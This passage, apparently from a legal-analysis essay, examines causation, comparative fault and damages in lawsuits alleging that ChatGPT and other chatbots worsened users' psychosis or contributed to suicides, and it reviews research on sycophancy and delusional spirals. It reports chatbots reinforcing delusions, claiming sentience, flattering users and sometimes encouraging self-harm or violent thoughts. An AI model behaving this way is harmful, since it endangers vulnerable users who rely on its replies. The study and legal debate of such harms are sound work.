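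No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI responded that it trains its models to direct people who mention self-harm to real-world help, according to Dunya News' *California man sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT worsened his mental illness* (2026).

Lines's lawyers call the chatbot "the accelerant" of his suicide attempt. *OpenAI faces suit after bipolar user's brush with death* (So, 2026) quotes Lines as saying that it "exacerbated my mental health episode". Both descriptions fit a claim of aggravation, which means making an existing condition worse. That claim is a sensible choice because the episode on the flight came before the conversations about being Jesus. His lawyers also say that his messages became incoherent and religious as OpenAI updated the model that winter. If the chatbot's replies contributed to that change, they might have helped to cause the episode on the flight too. But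 the religious exchanges for which the lawyers give dates all came after the flight, and OpenAI can argue that the incoherent messages were an early symptom.

In *The Psychiatrist's Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI* (Frances, Pierre and Simpson, 2026), the forensic psychiatrist Joe Simpson calls this a "chicken-or-egg question". He expects companies to argue first that excessive use was a symptom of an illness that arose independently. Lines can partly answer that argument with his own messages. On 22 March he objected that he was dealing with "GPT manipulation", and ChatGPT allegedly tried to convince him that it was real. If ChatGPT talked him back into a delusion he had begun to doubt, its replies probably affected the course of his illness. But he kept using ChatGPT almost daily in April and May and still recovered with medical help. OpenAI can cite that as evidence that treatment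 mattered more than the chatbot.

Tom, a hypothetical user, has bipolar disorder but has been well for three years. A defective chatbot repeatedly confirms his idea that he has a secret mission. He becomes manic, stays ill for 14 weeks and loses his job. Most users would have found the replies silly. If the jury decides that Tom would have stayed well without the defect, the eggshell plaintiff rule entitles him to compensation for the whole episode.

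Now suppose Tom was already manic when he opened the app, as Lines may have been. Under another California instruction, CACI 3927, he can recover for the worsening of his condition but not for the condition itself. Taft (2017), in *Understanding the Eggshell Plaintiff*, says this instruction and the eggshell instruction "work in tandem". If the episode lasted fourteen weeks but would have lasted six with a safer chatbot, the company pays for the extra eight. It also pays for the lost job if Tom's employer would have waited six weeks but not fourteen. His earlier episodes are probably the best guide to how long this one would have lasted. If the chatbot didn't affect the episode's length or severity, he receives nothing.

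It is hard to decide which of the two instructions applies to bipolar disorder, because a person has the condition even between episodes. The company may argue that Tom was already ill in May, while his lawyers will say he was only prone to illness. Jurors can more usefully ask how he would have been living that summer without the defect.

In a third version, Tom was well in May but had stopped taking his medication in March, and the jury finds that he would have had an equally severe episode in August anyway. The chatbot still caused his illness in May, but the company should pay only for what he lost by falling ill three months early.

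Courts have limited damages in this way even for a death. In *Dillon v. Twin State Gas & Electric* (1932), a boy lost his balance on a bridge, grabbed an electric company's wire and was electrocuted. New Hampshire's highest court held that if he would otherwise have fallen to his death, the company owed little or nothing for the loss of his life. The same reasoning limits what Adam Raine's parents could recover by proving only that ChatGPT hastened his death, since a jury may value a few months of life at much less than a full lifespan.

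A company would need evidence that Tom was about to relapse, not just that people with his diagnosis often relapse. The general risk can still reduce his damages for lost future earnings. If he would have lost a tenth of his working time to illness anyway, a jury could award nine-tenths of the salary he would have earned in good health.

### Dividing an indivisible harm

A death is an indivisible harm because a jury cannot attribute part of it to the chatbot and part to something else, as it could when separating eight extra weeks of illness from the original six. Everyone whose wrong was a cause of the death is treated as a cause of the whole, and jurors then divide responsibility according to fault.

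Until 1975, a careless claimant in California recovered nothing. That year the state adopted comparative fault, which reduces the claimant's award instead. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 405. Comparative Fault of Plaintiff* (2026), the defendant must prove that the claimant was negligent and that the negligence was a substantial factor in the harm. The council's similar instruction for product claims, *CACI No. 1207A. Strict Liability*, also covers careless misuse.

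A defendant can also blame people outside the lawsuit. Under the jury instruction quoted in *Hedding Kelton v. Madrigal* (2023), the defendant must prove that the other person was at fault and that this fault was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The jurors then assign percentages of fault that total 100.

An illness cannot be at fault, so it gets no percentage of the fault. If bipolar disorder accounted for most of a user's despair but the company was the only party at fault, the company's share is 100 percent. To pay less, the company has to show that some of the harm would have happened anyway or that someone else, including the user, was also at fault. This helps explain why OpenAI points to Adam's conduct and the people around him as well as his risk factors.

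Under joint and several liability, a claimant can collect the whole award from any one of the defendants, who must then divide the cost among themselves. California voters restricted this rule in 1986 by passing Proposition 51, according to the Supreme Court of California in *Richards v. Owens-Illinois, Inc* (1997). Under section 1431.2 of the California Civil Code, each defendant pays only its own share of non-economic damages, such as those for pain and suffering. Joint liability remains for economic damages, which include medical bills, lost earnings and burial costs. Jurors must therefore state the two amounts separately, under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3902. Economic and Noneconomic Damages* (2025).

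Suppose that in the first version Tom also suffers a permanent injury during the episode. The jury puts his total loss at $1,000,000, of which $400,000 is economic. It assigns 50 percent of the fault to the chatbot company, 30 percent to a clinic that carelessly cancelled his appointments, and 20 percent to Tom.

His own share of the fault reduces the economic damages to $320,000, which he can collect from either defendant. The company owes $300,000 of the $600,000 in non-economic damages, and the clinic owes $180,000. If both can pay, each ends up paying in proportion to its fault. If one cannot pay, the other must cover all the economic damages but only its own share of the non-economic damages.

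| Who can pay | Company pays | Clinic pays | Tom goes without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | $500,000 | $300,000 | $200,000 |
| Only the company | $620,000 | $0 | $380,000 |
| Only the clinic | $0 | $500,000 | $500,000 |

Under the European directive, the company would owe Tom $800,000 whether or not the clinic could pay, because a third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce a manufacturer's liability.

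The split matters even more when a user kills somebody. In 1991, a California appeals court decided that a careless bar owner could reduce its non-economic damages by the share of fault that belonged to a violent attacker. Suppose a jury valued the loss from Suzanne Adams's death at the same $1,000,000, again with $400,000 in economic damages and $600,000 in non-economic damages, and assigned 80 percent of the fault to her son and 20 percent to OpenAI. OpenAI would owe all of the economic damages but only $120,000 of the non-economic damages. Her estate could win on causation and still go without the other $480,000 if her son's estate could not pay.

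In California product cases, a strictly liable company cannot reduce its share of fault by blaming another business in the same product's chain of distribution, according to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1207B. Strict Liability*. The same guidance lets jurors divide non-economic damages among several defective products if the evidence gives them a basis to do it. OpenAI might argue for such a division against Zane Shamblin's parents, who say he used other AI products, but it would need evidence of what those products did to him.

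### Whether a suicidal user or a child can be at fault

If the user has died, his own fault can reduce what his family receives. To prove fault, the company must show that he took less care than a reasonable person would, which is an odd standard to apply to a suicidal crisis. English judges have reached different results depending on the person's state of mind. In *Reeves v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (1999), the House of Lords halved the damages for a man of sound mind who died by suicide in a police cell. In *Corr*, where the factory accident had caused severe depression, the Lords made no reduction.

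California's suicide rule leaves less room for this kind of compromise. Under *Tate*, a family suing for negligence usually has to prove that mental illness gave the user an uncontrollable impulse to kill himself. Jurors who accept this can hardly also find him careless for acting on it. If they decide that he could have stopped himself, the negligence claim fails before they assign percentages of fault. The user's fault for the final act should therefore matter mainly in claims that *Tate* may not cover, such as strict product liability.

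A company can still point to a user's earlier conduct, such as bypassing a safeguard or ignoring advice to see a doctor. In the third version, Tom stopped his medication, which a jury might consider careless. His lawyers could cite *Harb v. City of Bakersfield*, a 2015 decision quoted by the Judicial Council of California, in which an appeals court held that a patient's carelessness before treatment does not reduce an award for bad treatment. But a general-purpose chatbot has not agreed to treat anyone, so the comparison would work better for a system that posed as a therapist or, as Joshua Enneking's family alleges, promised to get help.

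Sometimes a defendant has a duty to protect a person from himself. In *Cowan v. Doering* (1988), New Jersey's highest court refused to let a hospital blame a suicidal patient for injuring herself, because preventing that was part of its duty. A family could make the same argument against a chatbot company, but it would be much weaker unless a court decided that the company had a duty to prevent suicide.

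Children can be at fault in California from the age of five, but jurors compare them with a reasonably careful child of the same age, intelligence, knowledge and experience. Adam Raine and Mathias Habib were both old enough to be found at fault. OpenAI could argue that a careful 16-year-old would not have disguised his questions as fiction. That is a fair point about a healthy teenager. Adam's parents can answer that he was too ill to judge the danger, and that a company selling to teenagers should expect them to test its limits.

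### The verdict against Meta and YouTube

The closest case a jury has decided is the social media trial in Los Angeles. The claimant, a 20-year-old known as Kaley, said that using the companies' services as a child had addicted her and "exacerbated" her mental health problems, according to Fortune (2026). Meta argued that her problems had other sources, especially a turbulent home life, and that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause.

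The Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for YouTube asked whether the company was negligent in the design or operation of its service, and then whether that negligence was "a substantial factor in causing harm". It also asked whether YouTube knew or should have known that the service was likely to be dangerous to minors. Jurors could answer these questions without identifying the main cause of Kaley's illness or deciding how much of it came from her family life.

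The jurors deliberated for more than 40 hours over nine days. According to Good Morning America, they answered yes to every question on negligence and failure to warn, each time by ten votes to two. California requires nine of twelve votes in a civil trial, so two more dissenting jurors could have prevented the verdict.

The jury awarded Kaley $3 million in compensation for her depression and anxiety and $3 million in punitive damages, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). The jury assigned 70 percent of the responsibility to Meta and 30 percent to YouTube. It divided the punitive damages in the same proportions, $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube, the Daily Journal reported.

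Those shares add up to 100 percent, so none of the responsibility fell on Kaley or her family. The jurors may still have believed that her home life made her more vulnerable, or that it caused a part of her illness for which they awarded no damages, but the total alone does not show which. The verdict does show that a plaintiff with a troubled childhood can win a claim that a digital service made things worse.

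The comparison with chatbots has limits because Kaley used the services for years, could testify about them, and did not have to overcome the suicide rule. Saved messages may give a chatbot claimant an advantage over her.

In June 2026 a judge refused Meta and Google's request to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Talk 650 KSTE's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026) reported that both companies were appealing by mid-July.

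In the autumn, lawyers for other teenagers and for the social media companies argued over what jurors should hear in the next round of trials. One dispute concerned alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*. Such evidence is relevant to causation because violence at home can itself cause depression and anxiety. The evidence can also turn jurors against a parent or distract them from the product, but it may help the claimant if it shows why a child was unusually susceptible.

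The same dispute is likely in the chatbot cases, where users often wrote about their families. A judge could admit evidence of violence that began before the user's decline and exclude incidents that an expert cannot connect to that decline. Excluding all evidence of the violence would mislead jurors about what the user's life would have been like without the chatbot.

### Where jurors put blame for the machine

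Some jurors may want to blame the chatbot itself, which cannot be a defendant or pay damages. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, studied what happens to that blame. They asked 199 Americans to each act as a juror in two of four invented cases. The cases involved a faked kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted files. None involved a suicide or months of conversation.

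The participants first divided fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI system, the person who used it, and the system itself. About 36 percent of those who passed the attention checks gave the system some fault in at least one case. The researchers then told everyone that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

Three participants had started with the same division of fault for the leaked manuscript: 10 percent to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI system. When they could no longer assign fault to the AI system, one gave all 15 points to the company. Another raised the other three shares in proportion, to 12 percent for the victim, 47 for the company and 41 for the user. The third gave the victim 25 percent, the user 45 and the company 30, which lowered the company's share by 10 points.

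Whether the second participant shifted blame unfairly depends on how much of the AI system's share the company should have absorbed. If the company should have absorbed all of it, blame shifted unfairly to the victim or the user in 73 percent of the 97 records that had blamed the AI system. If a proportional increase in the victim's and user's shares is acceptable, the figure is 27 percent. The lower figure is better evidence of a bias against victims and users, because a participant who only rescales the shares has not changed how much the remaining parties are blamed relative to one another. The study had no group that repeated the task with the AI system still included, so some of the shift may be ordinary inconsistency.

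The weight-loss case most resembles that of a vulnerable chatbot user. The victim had earlier kidney problems, and the AI system had recommended seeing a doctor. The researchers designed the facts to put about half the fault on him, but after the AI system was excluded, participants gave him 64 percent on average. One wrote that he had "ignored the warning to see a DR". OpenAI makes a similar argument about Adam Raine and the crisis referrals, and the result suggests some jurors would be receptive to it. But the participants were judging an adult who followed a diet, not a child in a suicidal crisis, and they did not deliberate together.

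Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability where two or more parties unintentionally cause an indivisible harm by carelessly deploying or using generative AI. That would probably not help Suzanne Adams's estate, because her son's attack was intentional. It would do little for the Raines either, because in the suicide cases the user is also the victim, and any blame that jurors shift to the user reduces the family's award. The family's lawyers would do better to ask the judge to tell jurors, before they assign percentages of fault, that the chatbot's replies are part of the company's product and not someone else's acts.

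## Whether chatbots can cause such harm at all: the scientific evidence

Jurors normally have to hear from an expert that talking to a chatbot can cause psychosis or suicide before they can divide fault for either. A judge decides in advance whether the expert may testify. The studies an expert could cite are recent, and most of them measure effects such as loneliness or a user's certainty of being right in a quarrel, which are milder than the injuries in the lawsuits.

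### How judges screen experts

One person's history cannot establish general causation. A student who becomes psychotic after months of chatbot use might have done so anyway, because psychosis often begins in early adulthood, when many people also use chatbots. Researchers have to compare many people to find out whether chatbots raise the risk.

Every claimant faces the same question, so a defendant can defeat many cases at once by persuading the court to exclude the experts who address it. Meta, Google and other social media companies tried this in Los Angeles in 2025, before the trial that Kaley won. Their lawyers indicated that excluding the experts could end hundreds of claims, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Social Media Judge Eyes Users’ Authority to Testify on Distress*. Judge Carolyn Kuhl asked whether ordinary witnesses could still testify about what social media had done to them.

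Federal judges screen experts under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence and a 1993 Supreme Court decision, *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*. They ask whether the expert had enough facts, used a reliable method and applied it reliably to the case. A method is more likely to pass if other scientists have tested, reviewed and accepted it. A 2023 amendment to the rule made explicit that the side calling the expert must show that the testimony probably meets these conditions. Hollingsworth LLP's *The Social Media MDL Shows Why Rule 702 Must Be Properly Enforced* (2026) describes an article in which the firm's lawyers complain that some judges still leave these questions to jurors.

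California's rule on expert testimony comes from *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012). Law360's *Social Media Giants Must Face Expert Testimony On Harm* (2025) calls it similar to *Daubert*. As Judge Kuhl explained in her ruling in the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2025), a judge must exclude an expert opinion that is speculative, relies on unsuitable material, or does not follow from the material it relies on. But the judge "does not resolve scientific controversies" and must not choose between experts who disagree.

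Kuhl discussed two appeal decisions that suggest how much scientific evidence an expert needs. In *Garner v. BNSF Railway* (2024), a railway worker had died of non-Hodgkin's lymphoma after exposure to diesel exhaust. The trial judge excluded the family's three experts because no study had linked exhaust to that cancer. The appeal court reversed, holding that an expert may reach a conclusion that nobody has published. It added that "the first several victims of a new toxic tort" should not lose their day in court because the medical literature is incomplete. In *Onglyza Product Cases* (2023), the claimants' expert relied on one clinical trial to conclude that a diabetes drug caused heart failure, although he admitted that the trial's result could have been chance. He also ignored observational studies that had found no link. The appeal court upheld the decision to exclude him.

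Judge Kuhl let ten of the eleven experts testify, Law360 reported. The companies had argued that nobody could separate the effects of a platform's features from the effects of the videos and posts other users supplied, but she found this objection too general. It will help chatbot companies less because their own systems write the replies. They could still ask an expert to separate the effects of a chatbot's design from the effects of the ideas in the conversation, since Judge Conway drew that distinction in *Garcia*.

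*Garner* should help the families in the coordinated ChatGPT cases, whose experts will also have little published research to cite. Because of *Onglyza*, those experts will have to address reassuring studies as well as alarming ones. Families in federal court, such as the Gavalas family, may face stricter screening of their experts. In March 2026 a federal judge excluded some general causation opinions in suits that blame heavy metals in baby food for autism and attention deficit disorder (Mealey's, *Causation Experts Limited In MDL Alleging Toxins In Baby Food*, 2026). That month a federal judge also excluded key opinions of the defence's experts in the social media litigation (Daily Journal, *Defense experts barred in federal social media addiction trial*, 2026).

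### Trials of loneliness and dependence

A randomised trial assigns people to treatments by chance, so the groups start out alike and a later difference between them probably comes from the treatment. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports such a trial, which researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran for four weeks. They asked 981 people to talk with ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

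The differences between the groups were small. After adjusting for time spent, the researchers estimated that the expressive voice reduced loneliness by 0.03 on a 1-to-4 scale compared with text, and emotional dependence by 0.11 on a 1-to-5 scale. Personal topics increased loneliness by 0.03 compared with a free choice of topic, but reduced dependence by 0.06. These results do not support the idea that a more humanlike manner makes a chatbot more harmful, at least in light use. The advantages of the voices faded among people who talked longer.

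Claimants are more likely to cite the results for heavy users. People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day finished the month lonelier (an estimated effect of 0.03), less sociable (−0.05) and more dependent on it (0.10). But the researchers did not randomise the amount of use. Although they adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, people whose lives got worse during the month may have turned to ChatGPT more.

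The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Average loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the four weeks, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain these changes. Participants averaged just over five minutes of use a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28, whereas Adam Raine was allegedly spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT by March.

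*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a smaller trial that did have a comparison group. Researchers assigned 183 people to either chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or human relationships, and a follow-up four weeks later found the word games more habit-forming. An expert for the families would have to address this result, and the best answer is that a trial of 183 people can easily miss a serious effect on a few of them.

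Neither trial measured suicide or psychosis, and trials of this size could not usefully measure suicide. At the world suicide rate of about 9 deaths per 100,000 people a year, researchers would have to repeat the MIT and OpenAI trial about 150 times to expect one death. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubled rate, they would need to follow roughly 260,000 people in each of two groups for a year. They would also have to intervene when they saw someone in danger, which would hide the effect they were looking for.

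Observational studies can follow people for longer. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, the app in *Garcia*, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Using the app for companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently through less contact with people. The researchers corrected statistically for the 63 percent who did not return, but this cannot fully make up for missing answers from people who had died or become too ill to respond.

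It is also hard to tell whether the chatbot use or the mental health problem came first. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), studies suggest that people with existing vulnerabilities tend to use AI more heavily. The report found no clear evidence that chatbot use causes any particular mental health problem, but it also noted a lack of systematic studies, so a defence expert could not fairly cite it as proof that chatbots are safe.

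### Experiments on agreement

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing the theory in the lawsuits because it varied how readily the chatbot agreed with people. In the most realistic of its three experiments, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their lives in an eight-turn chat, some with a model that tended to endorse what they had done and others with one that did not. On a seven-point scale, users of the agreeable model rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

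In the other two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a quarrel and read one reply. The effects were larger. Replies that agreed with them made people feel 2.07 points more in the right in one experiment and 1.55 in the other. A warm style made no significant difference compared with a mechanical one, and it didn't matter whether participants believed the reply came from a person or a machine.

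A design claim needs this comparison between similar users talking to an agreeable chatbot and to a less agreeable one. The results suggest that a family's lawyers should blame the chatbot's tendency to agree more than its friendly tone. They also raise doubts about reminders that a chatbot is not human, which California now requires for minors who use companion chatbots. If knowing that a machine wrote the reply does not weaken its effect, a missing reminder is unlikely to have caused much harm.

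The experiments measured opinions and intentions immediately after a conversation or a single reply, not suicide or psychosis. They are most relevant to the allegation that ChatGPT turned Zane Shamblin against his parents. A chatbot evidently can make someone less willing to mend a relationship, but a half-point change on a questionnaire is far less than a lasting estrangement.

### Delusional conversations and psychiatric records

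Researchers cannot ethically encourage someone's delusions for months to test the effects, so they have started with people who were already harmed. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected the conversations of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. One of them died by suicide while messaging. An AI model classified the 391,562 messages, and the researchers checked samples of its classifications.

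More than 70 percent of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and in 21 percent the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5 percent of their messages and expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56 percent of those 69 cases, but encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10 percent. When users expressed violent thoughts, it encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases.

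These logs are good evidence that chatbots sometimes reinforce delusions, but much weaker evidence that the reinforcement made anyone ill, because the researchers had no logs from users who stayed well and excluded any that showed no delusions. If chatbots flatter everybody about equally, something else must explain why these users became delusional and most people do not, though flattery could still have been a but-for cause in combination with that other factor. Conversations also tended to last more than twice as long after romantic messages, but Moore and colleagues write that such topics could promote heavy use or result from it.

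Medical records can show diagnosed psychosis. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 mental health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They found 28 patients in whom chatbot use appeared to have worsened psychosis. They judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of them, was the object of the delusion in six, and had triggered new symptoms in only three, who were previously healthy. If claimants resemble these patients, most will have a claim for aggravation, like Michael Lines, rather than a claim that a chatbot made a healthy person ill.

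Seventeen of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of 17 psychotic patients who had used chatbots in neutral ways, such as finding recipes. The researchers suggest that people may be most vulnerable early in the illness. Alternatively, doctors may look harder for a trigger during a first episode. Twenty-four of the 28 cases appeared in the notes after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, but more than half of the study period came after that date, and ChatGPT was gaining users quickly.

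Bergson and colleagues counted a case only if a clinician had written about chatbot use, so they may have missed many. They also defined "AI psychosis" as chatbot use that worsened psychosis, so their count depends on judgements about causation that doctors and researchers had already made, and it cannot prove those judgements right. They acknowledge that their design cannot establish causation.

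A similar search in Denmark covered nearly 54,000 patients, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. Chatbot use seemed to have harmed 38 of them, most often through delusions, suicidal thoughts or eating disorders. The researchers also found patients who used chatbots constructively, for example to understand their symptoms.

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradict medical advice. A substance had induced the episode, so the chatbot was at most one of several causes. A literature review, *The Parallel Consultation*, concludes that reports on individual patients can suggest how chatbots might worsen psychosis but cannot establish that they do. Counts of published cases can also mislead, since "Case 21" in *Conversational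 Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* is a letter by experts and "Case 22" is a review of other research.

### A simulated spiral

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) used a computer simulation to test whether flattery could mislead even a perfect reasoner. The simulated user revises her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. She starts out 50 percent sure of a claim that is true in the simulation, for example that vaccines are safe.

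In each round, the user states an opinion, which she picks at random in proportion to her current belief. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60 percent chance of pointing to the truth. An impartial chatbot reports one of them at random. A sycophantic chatbot reports whatever will most strengthen her belief in the opinion she just stated, making it up if necessary. She then revises her belief, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

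Each report changes her odds by a factor of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so one misleading report makes her 60 percent sure of the falsehood. She is then more likely to state it in the next round, which makes the chatbot more likely to support it. Once she has received twelve more reports for the falsehood than against it, her odds are 1.5¹², or about 130 to 1, and she is more than 99 percent sure.

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the simulated user became at least 99 percent sure of a falsehood. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened in half the conversations when the chatbot flattered the user in every reply. Flattery in only one reply out of ten raised the rate significantly. A chatbot that could report only true evidence misled the user less often, but still did so by choosing which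 truths to report.

A user who knew that the chatbot might flatter her was also misled less often. This gives some support to failure-to-warn claims, as long as the proposed warning is about flattery and not just about the chatbot being a machine. The most sycophantic chatbots misled this user less than moderately sycophantic ones did, because she noticed the flattery.

The families can use the simulation to dispute the idea that only someone already ill could be drawn into a false belief. But it involves no real people and doesn't model suicide or psychosis. Its "delusion" is a confident mistake that the simulated user would give up if the evidence changed, whereas psychiatrists define a delusion partly by its resistance to contrary evidence. The simulated user also hears only from the chatbot. A real user may have relatives who disagree with it, which is one reason the allegations about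 isolation matter.

### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that, in a given week, 0.07 percent of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15 percent had conversations containing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so those percentages come to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites OpenAI's data as showing that more than a million users have signs of severe mental distress.

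These numbers do not show that ChatGPT caused any of the distress. Crisis line staff talk to many suicidal people without having made them suicidal, and some people with suicidal thoughts will confide in any product that hundreds of millions use. To test causation, researchers would need the rate among similar people who do not use chatbots, or among users of a different version. OpenAI is well placed to make the second comparison, because it could give a less agreeable model to a random share of users and compare signs of distress some weeks later. It would have to look for those signs in users' messages, since it does not normally see diagnoses or deaths.

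Software also misclassifies messages. Moore and colleagues checked 133 messages that their AI model had labelled as expressing violent thoughts and confirmed only 82. They confirmed 69 of the 81 it had labelled as expressing suicidal thoughts.

### The Bradford Hill considerations

Epidemiologists often use nine considerations that the English statistician Austin Bradford Hill set out in 1965 to judge whether an association is causal. California courts accept the method but expect experts to apply it carefully. In *Onglyza*, the court found defects in how the expert handled six of the nine considerations.

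Strength is how much the exposure raises the risk, and neither the trials nor the hospital searches estimated this for psychosis or suicide. Consistency is whether different studies find similar results. The searches in Tennessee and Denmark found similar cases, but they have the same weaknesses. Specificity, a close match between one cause and one illness, is missing because psychosis and suicide both have many causes. Its absence is only weak evidence against causation, since smoking also causes many diseases that have other causes.

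The cause must also come before the effect, which Hill called temporality. It is the only one of his nine considerations that every causal claim must meet. Chatbot claimants may be unusually well placed to show it because saved messages are dated, though Lines's episode on the flight shows that the dates can also weaken a claim. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, loneliness and dependence increased with use, a pattern Hill called a gradient. But illness may also increase use, which would produce the same pattern.

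The case is stronger on plausibility. Chandra and colleagues describe a possible mechanism, and Moore and colleagues cite a trial in which a therapy chatbot reduced symptoms in adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders. If a chatbot's words can relieve a mental illness, they can probably worsen one. Coherence means fitting what scientists already know, and some theories of psychosis hold that uncritical agreement can help an odd idea harden into a delusion. The lack of a surge in psychosis since chatbots spread is consistent with harm, because an effect on 28 patients out of 215,712 would be too small to notice.

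Experiments support the claim that being agreed with affects people's judgement, but not that it causes illness. Chandra and colleagues offer a good analogy with teenage friends, who tend to become more anxious and depressed when they keep validating each other's negative thoughts.

An expert could reasonably conclude from this evidence that chatbots can worsen an existing delusion. The evidence that they can cause psychosis in a healthy person is weaker. The evidence on suicide is weaker still and consists mostly of individual case histories.

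### From many users to one

Courts sometimes use statistics about a group to estimate the chance that a product caused one person's illness. The relative risk, *RR*, is the rate of illness among people exposed to the product divided by the rate among similar people who were not. If the product causes some cases and prevents none, the formula is:

probability of causation = 1 − 1/*RR*

With a relative risk of 3, the product accounts for two of every three illnesses among exposed people, because one of the three would have occurred anyway.

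| Relative risk | Probability of causation |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 67% |

A claimant who relies only on group statistics needs a relative risk above 2 to prove causation on the balance of probabilities. In a design claim, the comparison group should be similar people who used a safer chatbot.

California judges do not always require evidence of a doubled risk before letting an expert testify. In *Garner*, the expert estimated that exposure to exhaust like the worker's would cause between 2,864 and 3,875 extra cancers per million people. An American man's ordinary lifetime risk of cancer is about 400,000 per million, so the relative risk for cancer as a whole was barely above 1. The appeal court still allowed the expert to testify that the exhaust was probably a cause of the worker's lymphoma.

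The formula is only as accurate as the relative risk used in it. If heavy chatbot users have three times the usual rate of psychosis, but half of the excess arises because people who are becoming ill use chatbots more, then two of every three cases among heavy users would have happened anyway. The true relative risk is 1.5, and the probability that chatbot use caused a given case falls from 67 to 33 percent.

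Relative risk can also mislead when a product hastens an illness, which the law can treat as causing it. Suppose that in a large group of users, 10 people a year would become psychotic without a chatbot, and that the chatbot brings each illness forward by up to a year. In the first year 20 people fall ill, so the relative risk is 2. Over ten years, 110 fall ill instead of 100, so the relative risk is only 1.1. The formula then gives a 9 percent probability of causation, even though the chatbot hastened all 110 illnesses.

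The formula can also mislead when risk differs among users. Suppose that a chatbot's safeguards fail for 1,000 of its 10,000 users. Of those 1,000, 12 fall ill, but only 2 would have if the safeguards had worked. Among the other 9,000, 18 fall ill either way. The total is 30 cases instead of 20, a relative risk of 1.5, so the formula gives each patient a 33 percent chance that the chatbot was the cause. The real figure is 83 percent for the patients whose safeguards failed and zero for the rest. A family with saved messages that show the failure should argue for the higher figure, and would need research on that kind of conversation to support it.

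If a chatbot prevented as many illnesses as it caused, the relative risk would be 1, and the formula would miss the harm entirely.

### What a psychiatrist could responsibly say

Joe Simpson, the forensic psychiatrist who raised the "chicken-or-egg question", expects experts to have little trouble evaluating symptoms and reaching diagnoses, according to Frances and colleagues. He thinks causation will be harder to establish without robust research on how chatbots affect people's minds, and compares the problem with the long debate over cannabis and psychosis. He adds that the claimant's lawyer, rather than any one expert witness, typically has to persuade a judge or jury that heavy chatbot use was not just a symptom.

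A psychiatrist testifying for Lines could responsibly say that chatbots can reinforce delusions, and that this one appears to have reinforced Lines's when he began to doubt them. If Lines's medical history supported it, the psychiatrist could add that his episode probably lasted longer as a result. That opinion would have to account for his brain injury, his medication, his sleep and the episode that came before the religious conversations. But the psychiatrist would go beyond the evidence by testifying that research has proved that chatbots cause psychosis in healthy people. A defence expert would also go beyond it by testifying that research has shown chatbots to be harmless, because the trials were too small and too short to show that.

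In a suicide case, the expert would have to rely much more on evidence about the individual. A clinician could explain how isolation or encouragement can increase the risk of suicide, then use the messages and the family's testimony to judge whether that happened. No study yet gives a probability that a particular user would have lived if the chatbot had responded differently.

Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the Danish study, believes researchers already know enough to call chatbots risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, but he also says a causal link is difficult to prove. Both views are reasonable, because a doctor can advise a patient to avoid something on much weaker evidence than a court needs to find that it caused an injury.

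## What chat logs can show and what they leave out

Research cannot settle one person's case, so claimants need evidence about the individual user. The most detailed evidence is usually the chat log, the stored record of the user's messages and the system's replies. Few other injuries come with a dated transcript of the alleged cause. But the log contains only these messages, and many of the disputed questions are about what the user thought and did the rest of the day.

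### What a useful record contains

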